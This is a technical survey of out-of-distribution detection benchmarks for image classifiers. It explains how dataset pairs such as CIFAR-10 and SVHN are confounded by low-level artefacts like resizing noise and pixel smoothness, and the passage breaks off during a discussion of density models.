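# Low-level dataset artefacts in image benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection

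## How image benchmarks for outlier detection are built and scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, or outlier detection, is the task of recognising when an input falls outside the data from which a machine-learning model learned. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle divides all its probability among those ten classes, so it labels even a photograph of a house number as something like a bird or a truck, sometimes with high confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned an average probability of 91% to whichever digit it picked. Hendrycks and Gimpel were concerned that a diagnostic system could fail on an unusual case without alerting anyone to check it.

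A detector gives each image a numerical score and compares it with a threshold. Images on one side count as inliers (in-distribution, ID), meaning they come from the training distribution or at least show one of the training classes. Images on the other side count as outliers (out-of-distribution, OOD). The scoring convention differs between papers, with a high score meaning "unusual" in some and "familiar" in others.

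Testing an outlier detector requires outliers, but nobody can draw a representative sample of everything a model was not built for. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and repurposed existing datasets because earlier work on anomalies often had low-quality or proprietary data. They train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, then mix that dataset's test images with images from a second dataset whose classes differ, such as the scene collection SUN, resizing where necessary. The detector scores every image, and its performance is measured by how well the scores separate the two groups. An image counts as an outlier if it came from the second dataset, and nobody judges whether each image is novel.

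*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a software suite for comparing detectors, describes taking outliers from a second dataset as the common practice in the field. It contrasts this with open-set recognition, a related field that splits the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown. Using a second dataset is convenient because the classifier can train on all of the first.

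### The standard pairs

Most small-scale benchmarks start from CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, or from CIFAR-100, which has the same format and 100 classes. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Researchers added the outlier sets gradually, in separate papers.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced two collections as outlier sets: Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs from ImageNet, and LSUN, which has images of scenes. Both contain larger images than CIFAR, so Liang and colleagues made two versions of each, one of random 32×32 crops and one of whole images shrunk to 32×32. They also shrank the 8,925 scenes in iSUN. SVHN, a set of 32×32 colour images of house numbers, seems to have first served as the outlier set for CIFAR-10 later that year,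 in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017). Textures, a set of 5,640 images of surface patterns, followed in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). By 2020 the list had settled enough that *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) presented six sets as common benchmarks: Textures, SVHN, the scene collection Places365, cropped LSUN, shrunken LSUN and iSUN.

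*MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) introduced a suite of outlier test sets for ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Huang and Li picked 110 plant classes that ImageNet-1K lacks from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They also picked 50 categories of nature scenes, such as forest and iceberg, from SUN and another 50 scene categories from Places. They took 10,000 images from each of these selections and used all of Textures. They selected by category, but some of the sets still turned out to contain ImageNet-1K classes. The images also differ in size. The iNaturalist images have a longest side of at most 800 pixels and the Places images a shortest side of 512, while the Textures images range from 300×300 to 640×640. At test time, Huang and Li resized all images to 480×480.

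Researchers still use all of these pairs. In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) remark critically that Huang and Li's suite "remains widely adopted to date". Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, test CIFAR-100 against SVHN, Places365, LSUN, iSUN and Textures, and ImageNet against Huang and Li's four sets plus one more. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses only SVHN, Textures and Places as outlier sets, while *DUO* (2026) uses LSUN, iSUN and Textures, which it describes as "commonly used" in the field. Even *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), whose title names the problem with such tests, includes tables of CIFAR-100 against SVHN, Textures, Places365 and Tiny-ImageNet. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, say that outlier sets are typically defined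 or collected in an ad hoc way, which fits the history above.

Outlier datasets are mainly divided into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, put CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet in the near group because they too show specific objects. The far group holds SVHN, Textures, Places365 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Zhang and colleagues explain that the far sets differ from CIFAR in both meaning and low-level statistics, which makes them easier to detect. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives nearly the same description. For ImageNet, nearness of meaning is hard to define because there are 1,000 diverse classes, so Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on them.

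### Four basic detector scores

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give a probability for each class.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, uses the largest of these probabilities as the score. A low maximum marks a likely outlier.

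ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a large constant called the "temperature" (1,000 in their leading example) and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. It then uses the top probability as the score, as before. The shift tends to raise the scores of inliers more than those of outliers, which widens the gap between them.

The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) directly, without the softmax division. Its simplest form is log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)), which is high for inliers and low for outliers. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus this energy score, so the energy score retains the overall size of the logits, which MSP discards. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image with almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

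*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score. The method fits one Gaussian per training class to the network's internal features, with a covariance that all classes share. It then measures the distance from a test image's features to the nearest class centre, scaled by that covariance. The full version repeats this at several layers, including early ones, and adds up the results using weights that a small classifier learns from validation images.

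### Three metrics and their chance levels

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector assigns a higher outlier score to a random outlier than to a random inlier. An uninformative score gives 50% and a perfect score gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on the share of outliers in the test set or on which group is called "positive".

FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, set so that 95% of true inliers pass. It is the share of outliers that also pass, so lower is better. The chance level is 95%, because inliers and outliers pass at the same rate under an uninformative score.

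Average precision, or the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), measures how well a detector finds outliers. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags, and the metric averages precision over all levels of recall. Its chance level is the share of outliers in the test set, so the same score can be good on one test set and no better than chance on another. For CIFAR-10 against SUN, Hendrycks and Gimpel report that MSP reached 97% with outliers as the target, where chance is 67%, and 89% with inliers as the target, where chance is 33%.

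Papers differ on which class they count as positive, which can make comparisons between their scores misleading. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich count outliers as positives, while Liu and colleagues count inliers. Both groups tested MSP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with wide residual networks and got nearly the same AUROC, 91.8% and 91.9% respectively. Their areas under the precision-recall curve were 66.9% and 98.3%. A large part of that gap must come from the choice of positive class, since the first group used one outlier for every five inliers, which put its chance level at about 17%. Their FPR95 values, 28.8% and 48.5%, also measure different things. The first is the share of inliers wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers, which reverses the definition above. OpenOOD counts inliers as positives in its first version and outliers in v1.5.

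Even under one convention, different metrics can rank detectors differently. Huang and Li tested the four basic scores on one pre-trained network, with ImageNet-1K as the inlier set. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in per cent.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.6 / 63.7 | 78.3 / 80.0 | 76.8 / 81.4 | 74.5 / 82.7 |
| ODIN | 89.4 / 62.7 | 83.9 / 71.7 | 80.7 / 76.3 | 76.3 / 81.3 |
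| Energy | 88.5 / 64.9 | 85.3 / 65.3 | 81.4 / 73.0 | 75.8 / 80.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 46.3 / 96.3 | 65.2 / 88.4 | 64.5 / 89.8 | 72.1 / 52.2 |

On Textures, the Mahalanobis score has the lowest AUROC of the four and by far the best FPR95. On iNaturalist, it does slightly worse than chance by both measures. How well this detector finds outliers therefore depends heavily on which dataset is used as the outlier set.

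### Semantic shift and covariate shift

Two datasets can differ in what their images show or in how the images look. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the usual formal definitions of both kinds of difference, where x is an image and y is its class.

Semantic shift means that the training and test sets share no classes: Y(train) ∩ Y(test) = ∅. For example, images of zebras are a semantic shift for a classifier trained only on cats and trucks.

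Covariate shift means that the distribution of images changes, P(train)(x) ≠ P(test)(x), while the relation between image and label stays fixed, P(train)(y|x) = P(test)(y|x). For example, a pencil sketch of a cat has the same label as a photograph of one. Typical test sets for this kind of shift contain corrupted, redrawn or sketched images of ImageNet classes.

The line between the two is less firm than the formulas suggest. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier with only two classes, "dog" and "vehicle". A cat is new by label, but the network may have learned something closer to "animal" versus "vehicle", in which case a cat is just an unusual-looking animal. They call this a semantically grounded covariate shift, and they excluded such classes when they built their own outlier set.

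Zhang and colleagues use a more general definition, which has a related problem. They call one distribution out-of-distribution relative to another if some region holds nearly all of the first one's probability and almost none of the second one's. Distributions with disjoint classes meet this definition. Read literally, a set of pencil sketches also meets it when the training set contains only photographs, even if both show the same classes. Zhang and colleagues do not intend that result, since they count a blurry dog as a dog and therefore as an inlier. So the definition needs a separate requirement that only class should matter.

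Most standard pairs contain both semantic and covariate shift. In the first *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues say that near sets carry only semantic shift and that far sets add obvious covariate shift. This understates the covariate shift in near sets. Tiny-ImageNet images, for example, are 64×64 and must be shrunk to fit a CIFAR network, while CIFAR's own test images need no resizing.

### The confound

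An image has class content and class-independent properties, such as average brightness, sharpness, traces of resizing, the camera used and the collection method. A benchmark pair labels each image by its dataset of origin. If the two datasets differ in both class content and class-independent properties, a score that depends only on the latter will also separate them, to the extent that the distributions of those properties do not overlap. AUROC, FPR95 and average precision are computed only from the scores and labels, so they cannot show whether the separation came from class content or class-independent properties. A good result is evidence that a detector recognises new classes only if the class-independent properties have the same distribution in both datasets or the detector is insensitive to them.

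A modest difference in a between the two datasets is enough to produce a high AUROC. Suppose that a is a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both datasets, with mean 0 for inliers and mean 2 for outliers, and that a itself is the detector score. The difference between a random outlier and a random inlier is then normal with mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41), or about 92%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. FPR95 would be about 36%, well below the chance level of 95%, even though the score contains no information about class.

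The designer of a real detector does not know in advance on which side of the inliers the outliers will fall. But if the score is the distance from the inlier mean in either direction, the AUROC in the same example is still about 86%. Datasets also rarely differ in only one property, and adding together two independent properties with the same gap raises the one-sided AUROC to about 98%. For comparison, MSP's AUROC of 91.9% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is what a single property with a two-standard-deviation gap would give. This does not prove that MSP relies on such a property, but the AUROC cannot rule it out.

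Several of the papers that set up these benchmarks contain early signs that networks use a shortcut when one is available. In their 2017 paper, Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give flat, unconfident predictions on SVHN images. With the threshold set to keep 95% of inliers, the share of SVHN images it detected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the share fell from 13.6% to 9.9% for Tiny-ImageNet and from 14.0% to 10.5% for LSUN. The network had learned what SVHN looks like but nothing useful about what else lies outside CIFAR-10. In the reverse experiment, an SVHN classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers also detected nearly all of Tiny-ImageNet and LSUN. It may have learned something broader, or photographs of objects and scenes may resemble one another when compared with house numbers; the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich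 found something similar with artificial outliers. When they trained on images distorted by noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

Liang and colleagues measured a statistical distance between the images in CIFAR-100 and those in each of their outlier sets, without using labels. Cropped sets tended to be further from CIFAR-100 than shrunken ones, although both versions come from the same source and classes, and Liang and colleagues concluded that detection gets harder as the two sets of images become more similar. This fits the idea that appearance matters, though sets that look alike may also be closer in content. Results in the 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues also suggest that appearance matters. Their distance score often separated LSUN and Tiny-ImageNet from CIFAR-10 better at the network's early layers, which mostly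 capture edges and textures, than at its last layer.

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that some researchers had criticised early benchmarks for using easy outlier sets, on which a detector could do well by picking up "superficial domain shift". It responds that recent work had moved towards near outliers. But the standard suites kept the far sets, and on some pairs of in-distribution and far-outlier sets, even trivial detectors that do not recognise objects succeed.

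## Resizing traces and pixel statistics: detectors that recognise no objects

Researchers have long used downsized versions of LSUN and ImageNet as outliers for CIFAR-10. Most of these images show things that are not in CIFAR-10, but faulty resizing also left noise in them, and a detector can identify them from that noise alone.

### How shrinking an image can leave noise

Take a row of 16 brightness values from a photograph of a gravel path, split into groups of four:

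90, 130, 70, 110 | 140, 60, 120, 88 | 60, 116, 96, 120 | 150, 90, 74, 90

From a distance the path looks an even grey of about 100. A program that shrinks the row to a quarter of its length must turn each group of four pixels into one, and the result depends on the method it uses.

| Method | New row | Sum of squared differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Average all four pixels | 100, 102, 98, 101 | 29 |
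| Average the middle two pixels | 100, 90, 106, 82 | 932 |
| Keep only the first pixel | 90, 140, 60, 150 | 17,000 |

Averaging each group of pixels gives an even grey. Keeping only one pixel in four gives a row whose brightness jumps up and down, because detail too fine for the new grid reappears as coarse noise, an effect called aliasing.

Many standard tools do roughly what the middle row of the table shows. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu) reports a test in which several popular image libraries shrank a drawing of a circle from 128×128 pixels to 16×16. PIL widens its averaging filter as the shrinkage grows, so all the original pixels contribute. OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow keep the filter at a fixed width by default, and their circles came out almost as broken as if they had kept only every eighth pixel. The functions have the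 same names in each library, such as "bilinear", so a researcher can easily introduce aliasing without noticing.

Parmar and colleagues were studying how to evaluate image generators, but the problem affects any dataset processed with these functions. They also found that JPEG compression, though designed to be hard to see, alters the features that a network extracts from an image.

### A score for smoothness

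Tack and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, a paper that mainly introduces a new detector, noticed artificial noise in the resized LSUN and ImageNet sets and blamed "broken image operations". To check whether the noise alone was enough to detect these sets, they used a quantity they call total variation. It is the sum of squared differences between adjacent pixels:

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all adjacent pixels i and j

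This is the last column of the table above, extended to a whole colour image. Their smoothness score is the absolute difference between an image's total variation and the average over the M training images:

s(x) = |TV(x) − (1/M) Σ TV(xₘ)|

The score involves no labels and no neural network. All it takes from the CIFAR-10 training set is a single number, the average. Tack and colleagues report these results with CIFAR-10 as the inlier set:

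| Outlier set | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| LSUN, original resized version | 95.7 |
| ImageNet, original resized version | 90.5 |
| SVHN | 85.9 |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 test images | 66.2 |
| ImageNet, correctly resized | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 |
| LSUN, correctly resized | 44.1 |

For the corrected LSUN set, Tack and colleagues drew 1,000 new images from each of the ten scene classes and shrank them properly. The corrected set still shows scenes, so its content is as novel as before, yet the AUROC fell from 95.7% to 44.1%. A value below 50% means that these images' total variation tends to be slightly closer to the CIFAR-10 average than that of CIFAR-10's own test images. The ImageNet comparison is harder to interpret because the two sets differ in more than resizing. The original has images from 200 classes, while the corrected one draws on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, minus four classes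 that overlap with CIFAR-10, so some of the drop could come from the change of images.

The 85.9% on SVHN is probably due to unusually smooth images. The score is two-sided, so it is also high for images that are much smoother than average, and many SVHN images show little more than a digit on a plain background. The resizing fault does not explain the result, because Tack and colleagues report the noise only in LSUN and ImageNet, and SVHN is already distributed at 32×32 pixels.

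The blends probably score above chance for the same reason. Mixing two unrelated images in equal parts partly cancels their pixel differences and halves the expected total variation. CIFAR-100, however, comes from the same pool of small web images as CIFAR-10, and the score is close to useless there even though most of the classes are new.

Researchers continued to use resized LSUN images. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), for example, lists both a cropped and a downsampled version of LSUN among its six test sets. Results on the downsampled version are hard to interpret without knowing which resizing method produced it.

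### Pixel colours and edges

A year before the smoothness experiment, Ahmed and Courville tried an even cruder detector on the same family of benchmarks in *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019). They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, and scored each test image by its likelihood under that mixture. The model treats pixels separately, so it has no information about edges, shapes or objects.

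| Outlier set | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| LSUN, shrunken | 99.8 |
| iSUN, shrunken | 99.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, shrunken | 99.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, cropped | 96.8 |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1 |

Most of these sets have 10,000 images, as does the CIFAR-10 test set, so the chance level should be about 50% if Ahmed and Courville used them whole. Four of the five results are then close to perfect, and Ahmed and Courville write that the method "compares very well" with recent detectors on those four. They point out that Tiny-ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. A detector cannot get 99% on this set by recognising new classes, because many of the images it must flag belong to familiar ones.

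Faulty resizing may have helped here too, even though the mixture ignores the relation between neighbouring pixels. Shrinking without averaging preserves extreme values that proper shrinking removes. In the gravel example, averaging leaves values between 98 and 102, while keeping the first pixel leaves values between 60 and 150. But faulty resizing can't be the whole explanation, since the mixture also did well on cropped Tiny-ImageNet images.

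Cropped LSUN is the exception. Ahmed and Courville looked at the images and found that most were patches of nearly uniform colour and texture. These patches look obviously different from CIFAR-10 photographs, but the model scores them as quite typical because their pixel values cluster near the middle of the CIFAR-10 range, where the fitted density is high.

Ahmed and Courville then ran an edge detector over each image and used the total strength of the edges as the score. Like the size of a compressed file, this "edge energy" reflects how much detail an image has. It reached an average precision of about 87.5% on cropped LSUN. However, they chose the score after looking at the outliers, and knew in advance that few edges should count as unusual. The result therefore shows that a simple score can distinguish cropped LSUN from CIFAR-10, but not that someone who had only seen CIFAR-10 would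 have chosen it.

They also ran the pixel mixture on a held-out-class test, which leaves one CIFAR-10 class at a time out of training and uses it as the outlier class, so inliers and outliers come from the same dataset. The mixture's average precision, averaged over the ten classes, was 11.2%. This is hardly better than guessing, which would score about 10% because each class makes up a tenth of the test set. On the same test, MSP averaged 34.9% and ODIN 36.6%. Both results are poor, but the two detectors' scores contain some information about which images belong to the missing class.

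### Linear detectors fitted only to inliers

There is less evidence for strictly linear detectors than for low-level scores in general. Neither total variation nor a Gaussian mixture likelihood is a linear function of the pixels. The best evidence for linear detectors comes from a test built on a linear model of raw pixels in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020).

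They treat a 32×32 colour image as a sequence of 3,072 numbers. From the covariances in the inlier set, they work out the best linear prediction of each number from the ones before it, then subtract the prediction and rescale the error. For inliers, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with one another, which statisticians call white noise. If an image's neighbouring pixels are related in a different way, the predictions go wrong systematically and some correlation is left over. The score adds up what is left:

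Q = d Σ ρ̂ₗ²

Here d is the length of the sequence and ρ̂ₗ is the estimated correlation between errors l places apart. Only the prediction step is linear, because the score squares the correlations.

The factor d helps to explain why low-level differences are so easy to detect. For white noise, each term d ρ̂ₗ² is about 1 on average, but a leftover correlation of just 0.1 gives 3,072 × 0.01, or about 31. An image contains thousands of pixel values, so a weak regularity that runs through the whole image can stand out clearly.

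Wang and colleagues estimated the covariances from inliers alone, but they used some prior knowledge about outliers to choose the lags. They kept only the lags that compare a pixel with those directly above or below it, because they expected outlier images to leave correlations there.

The table below gives some of their AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the inlier set. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces. PixelCNN++ is a deep network that predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that compresses and reconstructs images. The last column uses CIFAR-100 without its vehicles or any animals except insects, so that no class overlaps with CIFAR-10.

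| Detector | SVHN | CelebA | Part of CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-noise test, linear model | 95 | 67 | 60 |
| White-noise test, PixelCNN++ | 83 | 97 | 58 |
| White-noise test, linear model on VAE errors | 88 | 61 | 80 |
| Likelihood, linear model | 2 | 77 | 56 |

On SVHN, the linear version of the test beats the deep-network version by 12 points. It does much worse on CelebA, so linear statistics do not solve every pair. The linear test also did well with Tiny-ImageNet as the inlier set and CIFAR-10 as the outlier set, reaching 92%. Both datasets consist of photographs of objects, and OpenOOD v1.5 classes the reverse pair, with CIFAR-10 as the inlier set, as near-OOD.

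The linear test can't recognise objects, so its fall from 95% on SVHN to 60% on part of CIFAR-100 must come from a smaller difference in appearance. Flowers and furniture may be closer in meaning to animals and vehicles than house numbers are, but the test could use that difference only if it affected the pixel correlations. Wang and colleagues concluded that the differences detectors exploit on the usual pairs are mostly low-level. The 60% is still above chance, perhaps because some classes have typical textures and backgrounds even when the images are collected in the same way.

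The 2% in the last row supports the explanation of SVHN's smoothness score. An AUROC of 2% means that the single Gaussian used here gives almost every SVHN image a higher likelihood than a typical CIFAR-10 image. Consider two neighbouring pixels, each with standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Their difference has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05), or 0.32, so a difference of 1 is about three standard deviations from the expected difference, even when each value alone is ordinary. A Gaussian with such correlations therefore gives sharp changes a low likelihood and smooth images a high one, so we would expect a low AUROC if SVHN images are smoother than those in CIFAR-10.

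#### Histograms and digit statistics

Another shallow detector that learns only from inliers comes from medical imaging. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) count how often each brightness level occurs in a scan, which discards all information about where anything is in the body. They reduce the resulting histogram to a few principal components, the directions in which the training scans vary most, and score each scan by its Mahalanobis distance from the training scans.

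Across 13 tests on CT and MRI scans, the histogram method had a mean FPR95 of 25%. The best of six more elaborate methods had 31%, and those not designed for segmentation had between 59% and 84%. On several tests, the histogram method made no errors.

Reacting to brightness is often correct in these tests, unlike in the CIFAR pairs, because Vasiliuk and colleagues want a detector to notice a new scanner as well as a new body part. But they ran into the same confound with their set of healthy brains. Those scans also came from different scanners and lacked the contrast agent used in the training scans, so a detector could flag them without noticing the missing tumour. To reduce this problem in a set of brains with another kind of tumour, they kept only one type of scan from one scanner model.

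Leading-digit statistics are a more unusual candidate. Benford's law predicts that in many natural collections of numbers, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which gives 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. In *On the detection of anomalous or out-of-distribution data in vision models*, O'Mahony, O'Sullivan and Nikolov (2024) split greyscale images into 8×8 blocks, convert each block into frequency components and measure how far the leading digits of those components differ from Benford's law.

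O'Mahony and colleagues compared clean ImageNet images with versions damaged by blur, fog, noise or altered contrast. The damaged images usually departed further from Benford's law, except those with mild or moderate Gaussian noise. The researchers expect the method to be of little use for detecting new classes. They did not test it on a benchmark pair, so it is unknown whether digit statistics would separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, for example.

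### Simple scores on a trained network's features

Other simple detectors use the internal features of a trained classifier. They are weaker evidence about low-level artefacts, because those features can contain information about objects even when the score computed from them is simple.

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) replaced the class centres in the Mahalanobis score with a single overall mean, so that the score no longer used class labels. With a CIFAR-10 network and SVHN as the outlier set, the AUROC on the network's final features stayed at 93.9%.

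They then split the 512 feature directions by how much the training images vary along them. Classification accuracy was 94.1% with the nine directions that vary most, the same as with all 512, but only 20.5% with the other 503, where guessing would give 10%. Those 503 directions were nevertheless better for outlier detection. The class-based distance reached 94.1% AUROC with them and 88.1% with the first nine, so information that hardly helps to tell the ten classes apart is enough to detect SVHN.

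Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment does not show that this information is about texture or image quality. A direction that responded to written digits, for example, would be useless for telling cats from trucks, but it would flag a house number for a semantic reason.

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, also got good results from very simple summaries. Their detector takes the largest response in each channel of the network, ignoring where in the image it occurred, checks how unusual that value is compared with training images, and combines the results over all layers. On Lee and colleagues' 2018 benchmark, it matched or beat more elaborate detectors without tuning on outliers, and its test statistic took about a thirty-fifth of the time to compute. This is consistent with the dataset pairs being easy, but again the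 channels come from a network trained to recognise objects.

### Detectors trained on both datasets

A detector trained on images from the outlier dataset can learn whatever distinguishes the two datasets, so its success on that pair is much weaker evidence. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that deep networks trained to separate CIFAR images from SVHN images did so perfectly but did not generalise consistently to other outlier sets. The paper attributes this to the ease of the training task and calls it a form of overfitting to SVHN. Lee and colleagues' 2017 experiment with SVHN, described above, had a similar outcome.

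In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) addressed this problem by testing detectors on a different outlier dataset from the one used to set their thresholds or other parameters. They compared this with the usual procedure, which uses the same outlier dataset for both steps, over 46 pairs and 308 triples of datasets. They found that the usual procedure can give misleadingly optimistic results.

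Shafaei and colleagues tested one detector that is close to a linear classifier on pixels. It measures the distance in raw pixel values from a test image to its nearest training images, sorts these distances and feeds them to a linear classifier trained on both datasets. They conclude that simple methods like this work as well as more sophisticated ones on small images such as MNIST and CIFAR. On larger and more realistic images, all the methods they tried performed closer to chance.

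Even a little tuning can make a large difference. The full Mahalanobis method weights the layers with a logistic regression, a small linear classifier. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained it on 1,000 images, with CIFAR-100 as the inlier set. When the outliers in training and testing both came from LSUN, the AUROC was 98.2%. When the training outliers came from SVHN instead, the AUROC on LSUN was 43.4%, which is worse than guessing. The class-blind version of the score fell less, from 98.4% to 76.7%. With SVHN as the inlier set, there was almost no drop, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the pair of datasets.

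Researchers still sometimes tune detectors on the outlier dataset. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes SVHN as a "domain shift" whose appearance differs substantially from CIFAR-10. It sets aside 5,000 SVHN test images as optional training data for a calibration step and keeps the other 21,032 for evaluation. Although the two groups have no images in common, any regularity shared by all SVHN images is present in both.

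The most direct test of linear separability would be to train a linear classifier on raw pixels or colour histograms to tell CIFAR-10 from each of its usual outlier sets. Published figures for the standard pairs are hard to find, although the test would be easy to run. The evidence for strictly linear detectors therefore comes mainly from the few pairs Wang and colleagues tested. The smoothness, pixel-mixture and edge results add support for the broader claim that simple low-level detectors can separate the datasets.

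### What an easy solution proves

If a score with no information about objects reaches 95.7% AUROC on a pair of datasets, then no detector needs to recognise objects to match that result. A high AUROC on that pair is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find new classes. The pair is confounded because appearance alone largely predicts whether an image is an inlier or an outlier.

A deep detector doesn't necessarily use the easy solution. CIFAR-10 and resized LSUN differ in content as well as in noise, and a network could rely on either or both. For the same reason, the difference between a detector's score and the trivial score doesn't measure semantic ability. A detector that scores 96% might find the same images as the smoothness score, but for different reasons.

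Wang and colleagues' results show how much can be hidden in this way. On SVHN, their linear test scored 95% and the version built on VAE errors 88%, so the linear test looks better. On the part of CIFAR-100 with new classes, the linear test fell to 60% while the VAE version still had 80%. Anyone who had chosen between them on the SVHN pair would have picked the one that was worse at finding new classes in a better-matched dataset. Wang and colleagues take the VAE result as a sign that such models can pick up differences in meaning. I'd be cautious about that reading, since

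 the test still measures correlations between pixels, only after subtracting the VAE's reconstruction. On generated images with smaller differences in both texture and meaning, its advantage was no longer consistent.

To test whether a detector depends on an artefact, one must change the artefact while keeping the image content the same. For resizing, this means shrinking the same LSUN images with and without proper averaging and comparing the detector's scores. A large drop with proper averaging would show that the detector had relied on the resizing noise.

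Two datasets may still have low-level differences even if one simple score fails to separate them. The pixel mixture got only 58% average precision on cropped LSUN, but edge energy got 87.5% on the same images. The smoothness score is close to chance on the corrected LSUN and ImageNet sets, which shows that their total variation resembles that of CIFAR-10, but they could still differ from it in colour, framing or background.

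## Texture and image complexity in density models

A density model learns from unlabelled images how probability spreads over all possible images. One way to detect outliers is to fit the model to the inliers and flag any image with a low density, but the model can assign outliers a higher density than its own training images. This can happen because most of the detail in a small photograph is texture, and a density model has to account for every pixel, whereas a classifier can ignore whatever doesn't help it tell its classes apart.

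### House numbers score higher than the training images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into an equally long list of numbers through reversible steps. Training pushes these lists towards Gaussian noise. An image's density can then be calculated exactly from the density of its list under the Gaussian and how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image.

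Researchers usually report density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower value means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while images from SVHN, a dataset the model was not trained on, averaged 2.389. The difference comes to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values.

The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods lay higher than CIFAR-10's, so a few odd images did not cause the reversal. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. It also appeared with Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet and tested on SVHN, and with one trained on clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST). Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped. But a Glow trained on SVHN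 does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

### The Gaussian case

A model can produce this reversal even if it fits its training data perfectly. Suppose that each pixel value in the training data follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the others, and that the model has learned exactly this. The log-density of one value x is

log p(x) = −½ log(2π) − x²/2

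For data with mean 0, the average of x² is the variance, so the last term averages −0.5 for the training data and −0.125 for outliers with the same mean but variance 0.25. The outliers' expected log-density is therefore 0.375 nats higher per dimension (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, about 1.44 bits), or 1,152 nats higher over 3,072 values.

The outliers are close to the mean, where the density is highest. Hardly any training images lie there, because in 3,072 dimensions the central region has very little volume. An inlier's squared distance from the centre is about 3,072, give or take 78, and an outlier's is about 768, give or take 20. Practically every outlier would therefore have a higher likelihood than every inlier, giving an AUROC of 0%.

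Nalisnick and colleagues derived a version of this argument for flows. They approximated the log-density around a mean that both datasets share:

E_outlier[log p] − E_inlier[log p] ≈ ½ Tr{H (Σ_outlier − Σ_inlier)}

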